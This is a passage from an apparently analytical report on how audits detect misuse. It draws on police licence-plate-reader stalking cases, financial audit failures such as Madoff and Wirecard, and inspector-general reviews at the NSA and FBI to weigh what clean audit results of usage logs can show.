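Without those fields, reviewers can no longer group searches by officer and plate, so they can hardly detect stalking. Flock tells departments to ask the officer's own agency about a particular search, using an identifier in the log. Tiburon would have to make about 2,000 enquiries a month to check 1% of outside searches this way.

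Some older systems recorded even less. The City of Pleasanton (2026) said in a memo that one of its camera systems had never logged searches by outside agencies, so the city cannot determine whether an agency that should not have had access ever used the system.

### How officers' misuse came to light

The Washington Post found at least 50 law enforcement officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorised purposes. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases. In 26, investigators or prosecutors said that officers had spied on partners, former partners, former partners' new partners, or women they wanted to meet.

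*Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) gives a longer list. Its publisher, the Institute for Justice, is a law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras. Together, the two sources describe several ways cases surfaced.

| First clue | Example | Alleged searches |
|---|---|---|
| The officer told the victim | Braselton, Georgia | About 600 |
| Victims looked up their plates in published logs | Milwaukee, Wisconsin | Nearly 180 |
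| A former girlfriend complained to the police | Revere, Massachusetts | Not given |
| A reporter noticed a pattern in public logs | Indian River County, Florida | Hundreds |
| An audit | Little Rock, Arkansas | 28 in ten days |

The accused officer in Braselton was the police chief. He texted his former girlfriend that he had used Flock and promised not to look again. She later checked HaveIBeenFlocked and found that he had searched for her license plate and her daughter's hundreds of times over about 13 months. She had not felt safe reporting him to the department he led. State agents arrested him in November 2025, and he died before trial.

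The Institute for Justice says internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the cases, and that most surfaced after victims complained. This may well be true, but its list doesn't explain how most of the cases began. The institute attributes six to audits and five to reporters or news organisations. Four of the six audit cases date from May to August 2026, so audits may have become a more common source of cases.

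Both sources depend on cases that reached the press, the courts or public records. A victim is more likely to complain about an officer who texts her about where she has been than about one who watches silently. Cases that a department finds in an audit and resolves with a quiet reprimand may also be missing, which would make audits look less effective than they are. The overlap between the two lists would not give a reliable estimate of the total number of cases, because the Post took some of its cases from the Institute for Justice.

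Many of the known cases involve very large numbers of searches. Prosecutors or investigators allege that an officer in Lufkin, Texas, made more than 10,000 and that a sheriff's deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, made more than 6,000. A random 1% sample of all searches should include about 100 of the first officer's and 60 of the second's. If anyone was sampling these logs, the reviewers probably judged each search separately and accepted it. An officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, admitted labelling searches for a woman's car as "welfare" checks, according to a criminal complaint. Counting how often each officer searched for each plate would have made such cases stand out.

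Other methods are harder to detect. An Indianapolis officer allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. In Milwaukee, an internal affairs detective who had been investigating another officer for misusing Flock was charged with misusing it too.

Flock replies that officers who misuse its technology are a small share of its 140,000 active users. The 46 Flock cases amount to about one user in 3,000. This figure includes only cases that somebody detected and made public, but even a rate ten times higher would be only about one in 300. Flock is probably right that most officers do not stalk people with its cameras.

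Even if only one in 3,000 users misused the system in this way, a large department with 500 users would have about a 15% chance of having at least one who did. At one in 300, the chance would be about 81%. A low national rate is therefore a weak reason to trust a particular department's clean audit.

An officer fired in Niceville, Florida, told the Post that "pretty much everybody" there used the system improperly and that the department audited too little. The police chief replied that an audit had found only one person out of compliance. The officer had an obvious motive to spread the blame, but the chief's count includes only misuse that the audit could recognise.

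### After the automated audit tool

In April 2026, Flock released a tool that automatically scans a department's searches for suspicious activity, such as repeated searches for one car or searches by off-duty officers. The tool is optional, and a Flock spokesman told the Post that about one in four agencies had turned it on.

Many cases followed, especially in Georgia. Flock said the tool had led a department in Albany, Georgia, to fire five officers. The mayor of Savannah said the city's police department fired six employees after the software identified potential misuse (Croft, 2026, *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool*). DeKalb County suspended eight employees after an audit, though the county didn't say whether it had used Flock's tool.

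The mayor of Savannah said "the safeguards worked," and the department did catch officers, but only after two of them had allegedly made about 400 searches each. In CBS News' *Georgia sheriff criticizes Flock after audit ends with deputies fired*, a sheriff who fired deputies after an audit says that both law enforcement and Flock had failed, and that Flock's products should have included safeguards.

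A flag from the tool does not establish that a search broke policy. In McDonough, Georgia, Flock flagged 32 searches and the department concluded that none broke its policy, according to WSB-TV's *Police tighten Flock camera policy, one chief says* (2026). The tool could also miss an officer who looks up a neighbour once during a normal shift, or who asks a colleague to do it. A deputy in Hall County, Georgia, resigned after running ten searches for a co-worker who had no access.

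The rise in cases could reflect better detection, more scrutiny or more misuse. Better detection must explain some of it, because several cases that emerged in 2026 involved older searches. Georgia investigators arrested a former Polk County officer in August 2026 over searches from 2024 and 2025.

The first scan of old logs can produce a surge in detected cases even if the rate of misuse is constant. Suppose ten officers in a state begin misusing the system each year, and nobody catches any of them for three years. A new tool that caught everyone would find 30 officers in its first scan and about ten a year after that. Readers could mistake the surge for a rise in misuse and the later drop for evidence that the tool deters it.

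Public scrutiny grew at the same time. After residents raised concerns, police in Carrollton, Texas, began an audit and put one officer on paid leave (Brown and Freemon, 2026, *Carrollton police officer placed on leave amid audit on Flock camera activity*). In Georgetown, Indiana, a Washington Post reporter's questions about public logs led to an officer's arrest. Cases like these could have emerged without Flock's tool. Georgia also treats misuse of plate readers as a crime, which makes cases there more visible. Idaho's attorney general, by contrast, said he lacked the authority to prosecute a sheriff who had repeatedly searched for his wife's car.

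Misuse may have increased too, because officers are using the cameras more. Pasadena's officers ran 534 searches in January 2025 and 3,041 in December. Some of the alleged misuse happened after Flock released the tool. Investigators accused a dispatch supervisor in Conyers, Georgia, of more than 30 improper searches between April and July 2026.

The evidence best supports better detection and more scrutiny as the main causes, but it cannot show how much each contributed or rule out a rise in misuse. The Institute for Justice's list cannot resolve this because some of its dates seem to mark when the misuse began and others when it was revealed. Departments could answer the question better by applying the same test to each past year's log and publishing the number of confirmed offenders per 1,000 users, grouped by when the searches took place.

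### Atlanta's 79 searches

Atlanta Mayor Andre Dickens ordered an audit of the city's Flock use in August 2026. *Amid growing scrutiny, Atlanta police look to root out Flock misuse* (Abusaid, 2026) linked the audit to the growing number of officers fired or arrested elsewhere. The police department, the largest in Georgia, had not announced any allegations against its own officers.

The audit covered 115,578 searches from that year and flagged about 79 of them, or 0.07%. The headline of Abusaid (2026), *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*, emphasised the flagged searches, while 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (2026) reported that 99.93% of searches were within policy and training.

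Neither number is a rate of misuse. City leaders stressed that a flagged search might turn out to be proper, so the number of misuse findings could be from zero to 79. In September the police chief expected the investigation to take up to 60 days, and in mid-November 95.5 WSB again reported that it would finish within 60 days.

The 99.93% figure assumes that every unflagged search was proper. If all 79 flagged searches were violations and the audit caught only half of all violations, there would be 158, and 99.86% of searches would still have been proper. But one officer or dozens could have run the 79 flagged searches, and the city has not published a breakdown by officer.

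Atlanta could test its result without much work by having independent reviewers read a random 3,000 of the unflagged searches and check the reasons against case files. If the reviewers found no violations, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 120 of the unflagged searches were improper, provided they recognised every violation they read. The department has instead promised to audit officers' use every month. Monthly audits could catch a persistent stalker much sooner, but only if reviewers compare each officer's searches across months as well as within each month.

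## Financial audits that missed fraud

Audits of AI use are so new that outsiders have been able to check only a few of the clean results. Financial audits have a much longer record. US law has required listed companies to hire independent auditors since the 1930s, and later scandals have shown that some of the auditors' clean opinions were badly wrong.

### What a clean opinion promises

An auditor who gives a clean (unqualified) opinion concludes that a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances in all material respects. PCAOB's *AS 1101* requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement "due to error or fraud". The audit therefore covers fraud, but only if it is material, so a clean opinion can still be correct if a cashier steals $20,000 from a company with $1 billion in sales.

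The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, reminded auditors of this duty in a 2022 statement, *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*. The SEC warned that auditors who focus on the risk of error may overlook the risk of fraud.

### The audit risk model

Auditors plan their work with a formula that resembles the four-step chain for usage logs:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

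Audit risk is the chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement and the auditor misses it. Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's work fails to find it. TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement* calls the product of inherent risk and control risk the risk of material misstatement. The auditor can only assess those two risks, but can lower detection risk by doing more or better work.

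Suppose an auditor puts a software company's inherent risk at 80%, because its sales contracts are complicated, and its control risk at 50%. The risk of material misstatement is then 40%. To bring audit risk down to 5%, the auditor needs a detection risk of 5/40, or 12.5%, and so plans enough testing to catch seven out of eight material misstatements.

If the chance of misstatement is 40% and the chance of detecting it is 87.5%, the earlier formula for updating on a clean audit gives a 7.7% chance, not 5%, that accounts with a clean opinion are materially misstated.

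The model is less reliable when fraud is deliberately concealed, because one person can raise several of the risks at once. A finance chief who invents sales may also approve them, which makes the controls useless, and forge the contracts that the auditor will ask to see. If this raises control risk to 100% and detection risk to 60%, the chance that a misstatement gets past both the controls and the audit rises from the 6.25% the auditor planned for to 60%.

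Testing more contracts would hardly help if the auditor can't recognise the forgeries. Accountants call this nonsampling risk, and it corresponds to a reviewer's lack of sensitivity. The statistical appendix to an older version of the PCAOB sampling standard assumed that this risk was negligible. That assumption is reasonable for honest mistakes in a well-run audit, but much less so for forged documents.

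### How frauds come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, surveys its members every two years about frauds that people commit against their employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips first exposed 43% of the cases, internal audits 15% and external audits about 2%. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from outsiders such as customers and suppliers.

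The typical case lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and the typical financial statement fraud lasted 24. Investigators reported no attempt at concealment in only 11% of cases, and in 39% the fraudster created false paper documents.

The 2% figure makes external auditors look worse than they are. The median loss was $104,000, which would be immaterial at a large company, so external auditors had not promised to find most of these frauds. The frauds they found first had a median loss of more than $300,000. The survey's mix of respondents may also have affected the shares, since 22% were internal auditors and only 2% were external auditors.

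A more basic limit is that the survey, like the cases that AI providers publish, covers only what was detected, so it can't show what share of all frauds any method catches. ACFE asked each member to describe the largest case they had investigated, and it accepted only completed investigations in which the member was reasonably sure who did it. The 12-month figure also leaves out frauds that are still running.

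*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that detection relied more on employees, the media and industry regulators than on investors, auditors or the SEC.

### Estimating the frauds that nobody caught

To estimate how many frauds stay hidden, researchers need a group of companies that suddenly came under much closer scrutiny. The collapse of Arthur Andersen created such a group. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and journalists were looking too.

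Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred it. The estimate is a simple ratio:

share of fraud normally detected = rate revealed at other companies / rate revealed at former Andersen clients

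If 1% of the other companies and 3% of the former Andersen clients were found to have committed fraud, the normal detection rate would be one third. The actual estimate was close to that, at 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies had a known securities fraud. Dyck and colleagues divided that share by the 33% detection rate and concluded that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud each year, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

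The ratio depends on two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients were no more likely than other companies to commit fraud. If they were more likely to, some of the extra cases would come from more fraud rather than better detection, and the estimate of hidden fraud would be too high. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups for 1998 to 2000 on eight measures and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They repeated the comparison for frauds revealed between 2004 and 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. The difference in accounting restatements disappeared. Securities fraud lawsuits were still somewhat more common among former Andersen clients, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

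The second assumption is that the new scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. It almost certainly didn't, so the true detection rate is probably below one third. Dyck and colleagues therefore present their figure as a lower bound on hidden fraud.

The estimate is imprecise because one of the two measures behind it rests on only 21 frauds, and the other counts restatements, which can result from honest mistakes. The securities frauds in the 10% figure are only alleged, because the companies settled out of court. Still, all four of the study's measures gave detection rates of about half or less, which is strong evidence that auditors and everyone else missed a large share of misconduct.

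### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB inspects the work of audit firms and publishes how often it finds a serious deficiency. The table gives the rates for the six largest US firms, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
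| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller firms tend to do worse. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports a rate of 39% across all the firms inspected in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports a rate of 66% among audits of brokerage firms inspected in 2025.

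An audit is deficient if the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence for it, though the opinion may still have been right. Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) points out that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a company restating its accounts. The center represents the audit profession, and its figure may leave out some errors. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures, but not the company's own books. Inspectors therefore often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong.

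These rates also don't measure the overall quality of a firm's audits, because inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky. At EY, they chose only 12 of the 64 audits at random, and all three deficient audits were among the other 52. Finding no deficiencies in 12 random picks puts a 95% upper limit of about 22% on the share of EY's audits that were deficient. Inspectors also read only parts of each audit they chose.

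The Big Four's combined rate fell from 20% to 8% in a single year. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, but CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that the regulator may have become more lenient, since the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post calculates a 1 in 14,000 probability of such a fall happening by chance, but this calculation cannot separate better audits from softer inspections or an easier mix of audits. The post acknowledges that the rest of its argument is speculative because the inspection process is confidential. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports the opposite trend internationally, with regulators finding problems in a growing share of inspected audits since 2022.

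### Madoff's trades

Bernard Madoff's investment firm paid departing clients with other clients' money while claiming to buy shares and options for its clients. Friehling & Horowitz, a tiny accounting practice, gave the firm clean audit opinions for years. David Friehling, the practice's accountant, later pleaded guilty to fraud charges.

*Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, a 2009 report by the SEC's inspector general, found that the agency received six substantive complaints and conducted three examinations and two investigations between 1992 and 2008. Staff noticed contradictions in what Madoff told them but never properly checked his trades against records held by a third party.

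During one examination, staff drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for Madoff's trading data, but didn't send it because they thought the data would take too long to review. In another, examiners wrote to a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use for his trades. It replied that it had no such activity for that period, and the examiners didn't follow up.

In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company, which holds shares on behalf of US brokers. He later told the inspector general that he had expected one call to the company to end the fraud. According to the inspector general, Madoff's statements for a single client fund in early 2005 showed about $2.5 billion of shares in large US companies, but his account at the depository held less than $18 million of them.

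Madoff's staff had made the documents in his office consistent with one another, so examiners could have read every one without noticing that any trades were missing. But a single outside record would have contradicted them all. The fraud lasted until December 2008, when clients asked for more money than Madoff had and he confessed to his sons.

### Wirecard's bank balances

Unlike the SEC's examiners, the auditors of Wirecard, a German payments company, sought outside evidence for the most important number, but much of it reached them through unreliable channels. Wirecard claimed to hold large sums in accounts that a trustee managed for it in Asia. In June 2020 the Financial Times reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had gone three years without asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held up to €1 billion of this money. EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and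 Wirecard.

By then, Wirecard claimed that the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents describing its accounts were false. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency within days.

EY blamed an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world, and argued that even extensive audit work may not uncover such collusion. That defence is partly reasonable, because a dishonest trustee can make a false balance look independently confirmed. But asking the bank directly is a basic procedure, and direct checks eventually exposed the fraud. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties, fined it €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients for two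 years.

The Financial Times published a whistleblower's allegations about Wirecard's accounting in early 2019, months before EY gave the company's 2018 accounts a clean opinion.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) assessed Facebook's privacy controls rather than its accounts, so this case is the closest of the three to an audit of usage logs. A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, required Facebook to hire an outside assessor every two years. PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that the privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

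A researcher's quiz app collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, mostly friends of those who used the app, and the researcher passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper in December 2015, ten months into PwC's assessment period. The published version of the assessment, which is partly redacted, does not mention the incident. The public learned the scale of the problem in March 2018.

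The scope of the work probably explains more of this failure than the quality of the testing. PwC assessed controls that Facebook had described, using criteria based on Facebook's own account of its privacy programme. A control can work as described and still allow harm. When the app collected most of the data, Facebook's rules let apps request information about users' friends, so much of the collection would have looked normal. The later transfer to Cambridge Analytica happened outside Facebook's systems.

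The lawyer Megan Gray argued more broadly in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that many people mistake these assessments for audits, although the assessor may rely heavily on management's statements. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and tightened the rules. Assessors must now base their conclusions on their own fact-gathering, sampling and testing rather than mainly on what management tells them.

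### Audits as a deterrent

A list of scandals leaves out the frauds that people didn't commit because they expected an audit. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) reports an experiment that measured this effect in about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken arranged for some villages to learn in advance that an audit was certain. Engineers then dug samples from the finished roads to estimate their actual cost.

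Making an audit certain reduced the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points. Engineers measured the roads separately, so the fall could not simply reflect better concealment in the paperwork. But a good deal of money still went missing, and projects facing an audit gave more jobs to officials' relatives, favouritism that auditors were less likely to punish.

How auditors are hired also affects how well they deter misconduct. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and had other auditors repeat some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant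 met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

The evidence is weaker for fraud inside organisations. ACFE found that surprise audits, management reviews and proactive data monitoring were each associated with frauds that caused about half the losses and lasted about half as long. Organisations with these controls may also be better run in other ways, so the controls may explain only part of the difference.

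Some companies also receive clean opinions because auditors found errors and the companies corrected them before publishing their accounts. The public sees only the corrected accounts and the clean opinion.

### From accounts to usage logs

The Madoff and Wirecard cases suggest that an auditor of usage logs should get outside records directly from whoever keeps them. At the hospital, that could mean getting the duty roster from the payroll office instead of a copy from the ward manager. An AI provider that charges by the amount of text processed could compare its bills with its logs. A large gap would mean that records were missing, but a match would not show what anyone had used the system for.

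Such comparisons are easier in accounting than with AI usage logs, because a bank, customer or supplier usually has its own record of a payment. A request to a chatbot may leave no trace outside the provider's log. Tips may also be rarer, because a person can misuse an AI system alone, without a colleague or supplier who might notice.

In other ways, usage logs are easier to audit. Software creates them at the time of use, while people prepare many of the documents behind financial accounts. An ordinary nurse cannot rewrite the hospital's log the way Madoff's staff could produce whatever trading records they needed, so the Madoff and Wirecard cases are most comparable when the organisation that keeps the log has something to hide. Software can also scan every session each day. In the ACFE cases, frauds first caught by automated monitoring had lasted a median of about seven months, compared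 with 12 months for those exposed by tips.

The Andersen estimate that only a third of fraud is detected does not apply to AI misuse, which involves different people, rules and records. But organisations can copy the method and improve on it by choosing at random which groups to scrutinise. Suppose the hospital's routine audit finds that 1% of staff snooped. The hospital then picks a quarter of its wards at random, investigates the same months there much more thoroughly, and finds that 3% of staff snooped. Allowing for chance differences between wards, the routine audit caught at most about a third of the snoopers.

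## Inspectors general and government oversight

An inspector general audits and investigates a government agency from the inside. Most large US federal agencies have one, supported by a staff of auditors and investigators. DHS OIG (2022), the inspector general's office at the Department of Homeland Security, describes its purpose as preventing and detecting fraud, waste and abuse. The office reports to the department's secretary and to Congress, which makes a bad finding harder to hide. The department can still restrict who reads a finding, as it did with the results of the latest airport tests.

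Inspectors general are more independent of the officials they audit than of the president, who can fire those at the largest agencies. *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*, by the advocacy group American Oversight, describes the dismissal of more than a dozen in the first week of Donald Trump's second term. An inspector general who could be fired over a harsh report has a reason to soften it.

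Inspectors general can also have gaps in their authority. According to DOJ OIG (2003), the attorney general authorized the Justice Department's inspector general in July 2001 to investigate misconduct throughout the department, including at the FBI, and Congress later wrote this into law. The FBI had arrested one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen, for spying before the attorney general acted.

### Deliberate misuse at the NSA

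The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and auditors review logs of its analysts' searches. In August 2013 Senator Charles Grassley asked the agency's inspector general how often staff had deliberately misused its surveillance systems. NSA OIG (2013) reported 12 substantiated cases since 1 January 2003. Two more investigations were open, and the office was reviewing another allegation.

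| How the case came to light | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of search logs | 4 | A service member searched for a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access |
| The employee's own admission, or a polygraph test | 5 | An employee facing a polygraph in 2011 admitted looking up his girlfriend's phone number in 2004 |
| A tip | 1 | A woman suspected that the employee she was seeing was listening to her calls |
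| Not stated | 2 | An employee searched for his girlfriend's phone number many times |

Log audits could catch misuse quickly. One caught the service member after four days, while the man in the tip case had been listening to women's calls for about five years. But all four cases that log audits caught were improper searches. In at least four other cases, the employee had told the system to start collecting someone's communications, and the inspector general doesn't credit a log audit with finding any of them. Auditors may have checked collection orders less closely than searches, or found the reasons for them more convincing.

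Even if log audits also uncovered the two unexplained cases, they found only half of the 12. The true detection rate could be much lower, because the list includes only known cases. It also leaves out honest mistakes and cases that investigators could not prove. EPIC's *NSA Inspector General Issues First Unclassified Report* (2018) describes later findings of improper searches of Americans' data and many breaches of the agency's network security rules.

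The agency also reported every quarter to the Intelligence Oversight Board, which advises the president. For the quarter ending in September 2012, it told the board that it had "no reason to believe" its activities had been unlawful, apart from those it had reported (NSA, 2013). Like "nothing came to our attention", this is an assurance the agency could give sincerely while missing cases like the 2004 search, which the employee kept to himself for seven years.

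Seven of the 12 employees retired or resigned before anyone disciplined them. Losing a career is a serious penalty, but an employee close to retirement may have lost little by leaving.

### Robert Hanssen's searches

Hanssen spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. According to DOJ OIG's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he ran thousands of searches in the bureau's computerised case files for secret material he had no need to see. He also searched for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians, to check whether anyone suspected him.

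The system could produce an audit trail of these searches, but the FBI reviewed audit trails only after an allegation of wrongdoing, and it did not investigate Hanssen until late 2000. The inspector general concluded that an audit would have flagged him for investigation, since he would have struggled to explain why he kept looking up his own address. In the four-step chain, the system recorded the misuse, but nobody selected the records for review, so there was no chance of a finding, however obvious the searches were.

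Hanssen told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought there was a very high risk of being caught. A convicted spy's account of his own motives is weak evidence, but Hanssen was careless in many ways, which is consistent with his claim. For example, he deposited much of his spying money in a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters.

When the FBI did notice something, it accepted his excuses. Its computer specialists once found that he had tried to install password-cracking software. He claimed he needed it to connect a colour printer, and he suffered no consequences.

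The FBI had also cleared itself much earlier. In late 1986 it learned that the Soviets had arrested its two most important sources inside the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. A six-person task force looked into whether a spy at the FBI had betrayed them. The task force could not work out who had access to the two cases because document controls were so poor, so it investigated no employee who knew about them. In September 1987 it still reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI. Hanssen had named both men to the KGB in October 1985, four months after Aldrich Ames, a spy at the CIA, did.

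The task force's statement that it had no evidence of a spy in the FBI was probably true. But without records of who had read the files, it had little chance of finding any, so its report gave little reason to think the FBI had no spy. The bureau later spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer, and turned to Hanssen only after it received information identifying him.

After the arrest, the FBI began using its audit trails more, but the agents in charge of each case, not an independent auditor, reviewed them. Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007) reports that the inspector general still found gaps four years after the review.

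### The FBI's surveillance applications

The FBI needs permission from a special court to wiretap or search people in the United States under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The court hears only the government's side, so it depends on the FBI to get the facts right. Since 2001 the bureau has required agents to keep a "Woods file" for each application, with a document to support every factual statement. A supervisor must check the file and sign a form.

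In 2019 Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's inspector general, found serious errors in all four applications to monitor one person in the FBI's investigation of Russia and the 2016 Trump campaign. He then began an audit to learn whether that case was exceptional.

Lawyers in the FBI's field offices and in the department's National Security Division already checked a few applications each year. In *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, Horowitz (2020) looked at 34 of their reports, which covered 42 applications. The lawyers had found about 390 problems, including typing errors, in 39 of the 42 applications, and had classed none of them as material.

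These checks had two weaknesses. Field offices knew in advance which applications the lawyers would check, so they had time to find missing documents. The National Security Division, which was supposed to decide whether an error was material, had also not formally received the field office lawyers' results. Those results accounted for about 250 of the 390 problems, so the division had apparently never judged whether most of the problems were material.

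The inspector general's team visited eight field offices and picked 29 applications from more than 700. The FBI could not find the original Woods file for four of them. In each of the other 25, the auditors found statements that the file contradicted or did not clearly support, with an average of about 20 problems per application.

The auditors picked the applications by judgement. If they had picked them at random, finding problems in all 29 would have given 95% confidence that at least 90% of the applications had problems. Their sample doesn't support that calculation, and it may have had an unusually high share of missing files. Four of the 29 files were missing, or 14%. When the FBI then checked its files for more than 7,000 applications, including some on foreigners, the inspector general counted at least 183 that were missing or incomplete, or 2.6%. Even if the true number is higher,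 the sample is a poor guide to how many files were missing. It is much better evidence that unsupported statements were not confined to one case.

The final report, DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), counts more than 400 failures to follow the rules. The Justice Department notified the court of 209 errors in the 29 applications. In another 209 places, the Woods file lacked the right document, but the FBI later found support for the statement elsewhere.

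The Department of Justice had given a much more reassuring account. Its *Statement of Assistant Attorney General for National Security John C. Demers*, issued in August 2020, said the department's review had found only two material errors, neither of which invalidated the court's permission. The department raised that count to four in October.

### How both accounts could be accurate

The inspector general and the department were answering different questions about the same 29 applications.

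| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many applications met the FBI's rules for Woods files? | None of 29 |
| How many contained an error that the department reported to the court? | 27 of 29 |
| What share of factual statements had such errors? | 64 of about 2,651 (2.4%) in the first 14 applications reviewed |
| How many errors could have influenced the court? | 4, in three applications |
| How many undermined the case for surveillance, in the department's view? | None |

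The first 14 applications averaged about 190 factual statements each, so even at an error rate of 2.4%, a typical application would contain four or five errors. A critic could therefore truthfully report that almost every application had errors, even though the department would also be right that almost every statement was correct.

The two sides also searched different records. The inspector general's auditors checked only whether the Woods file supported a statement. According to the Department of Justice's *Supplemental Response to the Court's Order Dated April 3, 2020* (2020), the government's own reviewers searched the rest of the FBI's records as well. The wider search was a fair way to find out whether a statement was true, but it could not show that anyone had verified the statement before the FBI asked for permission to spy on somebody, which is what the Woods file was meant to show.

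The department classed an error as material if it could have influenced the court's finding of probable cause for surveillance. One material error was a statement that the target supported a particular group, when the evidence showed support only for a cause. Another application said that a target was returning from a country of particular concern to counterintelligence agents, but the document in the file named a country on a different continent. The department did not class that error as material. It may have had good reasons, such as strong evidence elsewhere in the application. But the department was judging mistakes in its own applications, and the inspector general did not separately assess whether they were material.

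A low count of material errors is also weak evidence that the FBI included all the relevant facts. Statements in an application can match their supporting documents while the application omits something that would have changed the judge's mind. The inspector general did not look for such omissions in the audit, though the department did find a few in its follow-up. In May 2020, the National Security Division began checking a sample of applications specifically for missing facts.

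Some official statements made the results look better than they were. In July 2020 the FBI said the 201 non-material errors known at the time included minor spelling mistakes and slight date inaccuracies, but did not mention that 124 of them were neither. The government also told the court that the FBI had accounted for all its Woods files. An FBI official told the auditors that these included files that field offices had found incomplete and then rebuilt. The government did not tell the court how many files had been rebuilt.

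The department's internal reviewers did catch material errors in two other warrant applications, which the government reported to the court (Federal Times, *DOJ finds errors in additional warrant applications*, 2020). The department also promised more reviewers and unannounced visits, and it stopped telling field offices in advance which applications it would check.

### Clean reports that inspectors general withdrew

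Inspectors general have also retracted favourable reports. Government Executive's *Homeland Security Watchdog Issues Unusual Retraction of 13 FEMA Reports* (2019) describes how the Homeland Security inspector general's office retracted 13 reports on the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The reports, from 2015 to 2017, generally concluded that FEMA's initial response to a disaster had been effective.

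The office traced the problem to changes that two of its senior officials had made in 2011. Its teams had previously visited selected disasters to help FEMA work better. Under the new approach, they went to every disaster and judged whether the response was effective, but nobody set criteria for "effective". The reports were supposed to meet formal government auditing standards, but managers had not made that clear to all the staff. The teams began following a formula that produced mostly positive reports, which staff came to think of as "feel good" reports.

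All of these causes can occur without anyone hiding evidence. An auditor with no criteria has no rule to test against and so can hardly reach a finding. The retraction means that the 13 reports were not good evidence that FEMA had responded well to those disasters, though it doesn't show that FEMA responded badly.

Members of the House oversight committee complained about inaccuracies in July 2017, which prompted the office to conduct an internal review in March 2018 that led to the retractions. John Kelly, one of the two officials behind the 2011 changes, had since become acting inspector general. He recused himself from a broader review of what had gone wrong, and an assistant inspector general led it instead. HSToday reports that Jennifer Costello, who succeeded Kelly, said the reports had wasted millions of taxpayer dollars.

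Auditors could not give an opinion on the Marine Corps's budget accounts for 2010 and 2011. Because documents from earlier years were hard to find, the Defense Department narrowed the 2012 audit to activity under that year's budget. The department's inspector general gave this smaller set of accounts a clean opinion in December 2013 but later withdrew it.

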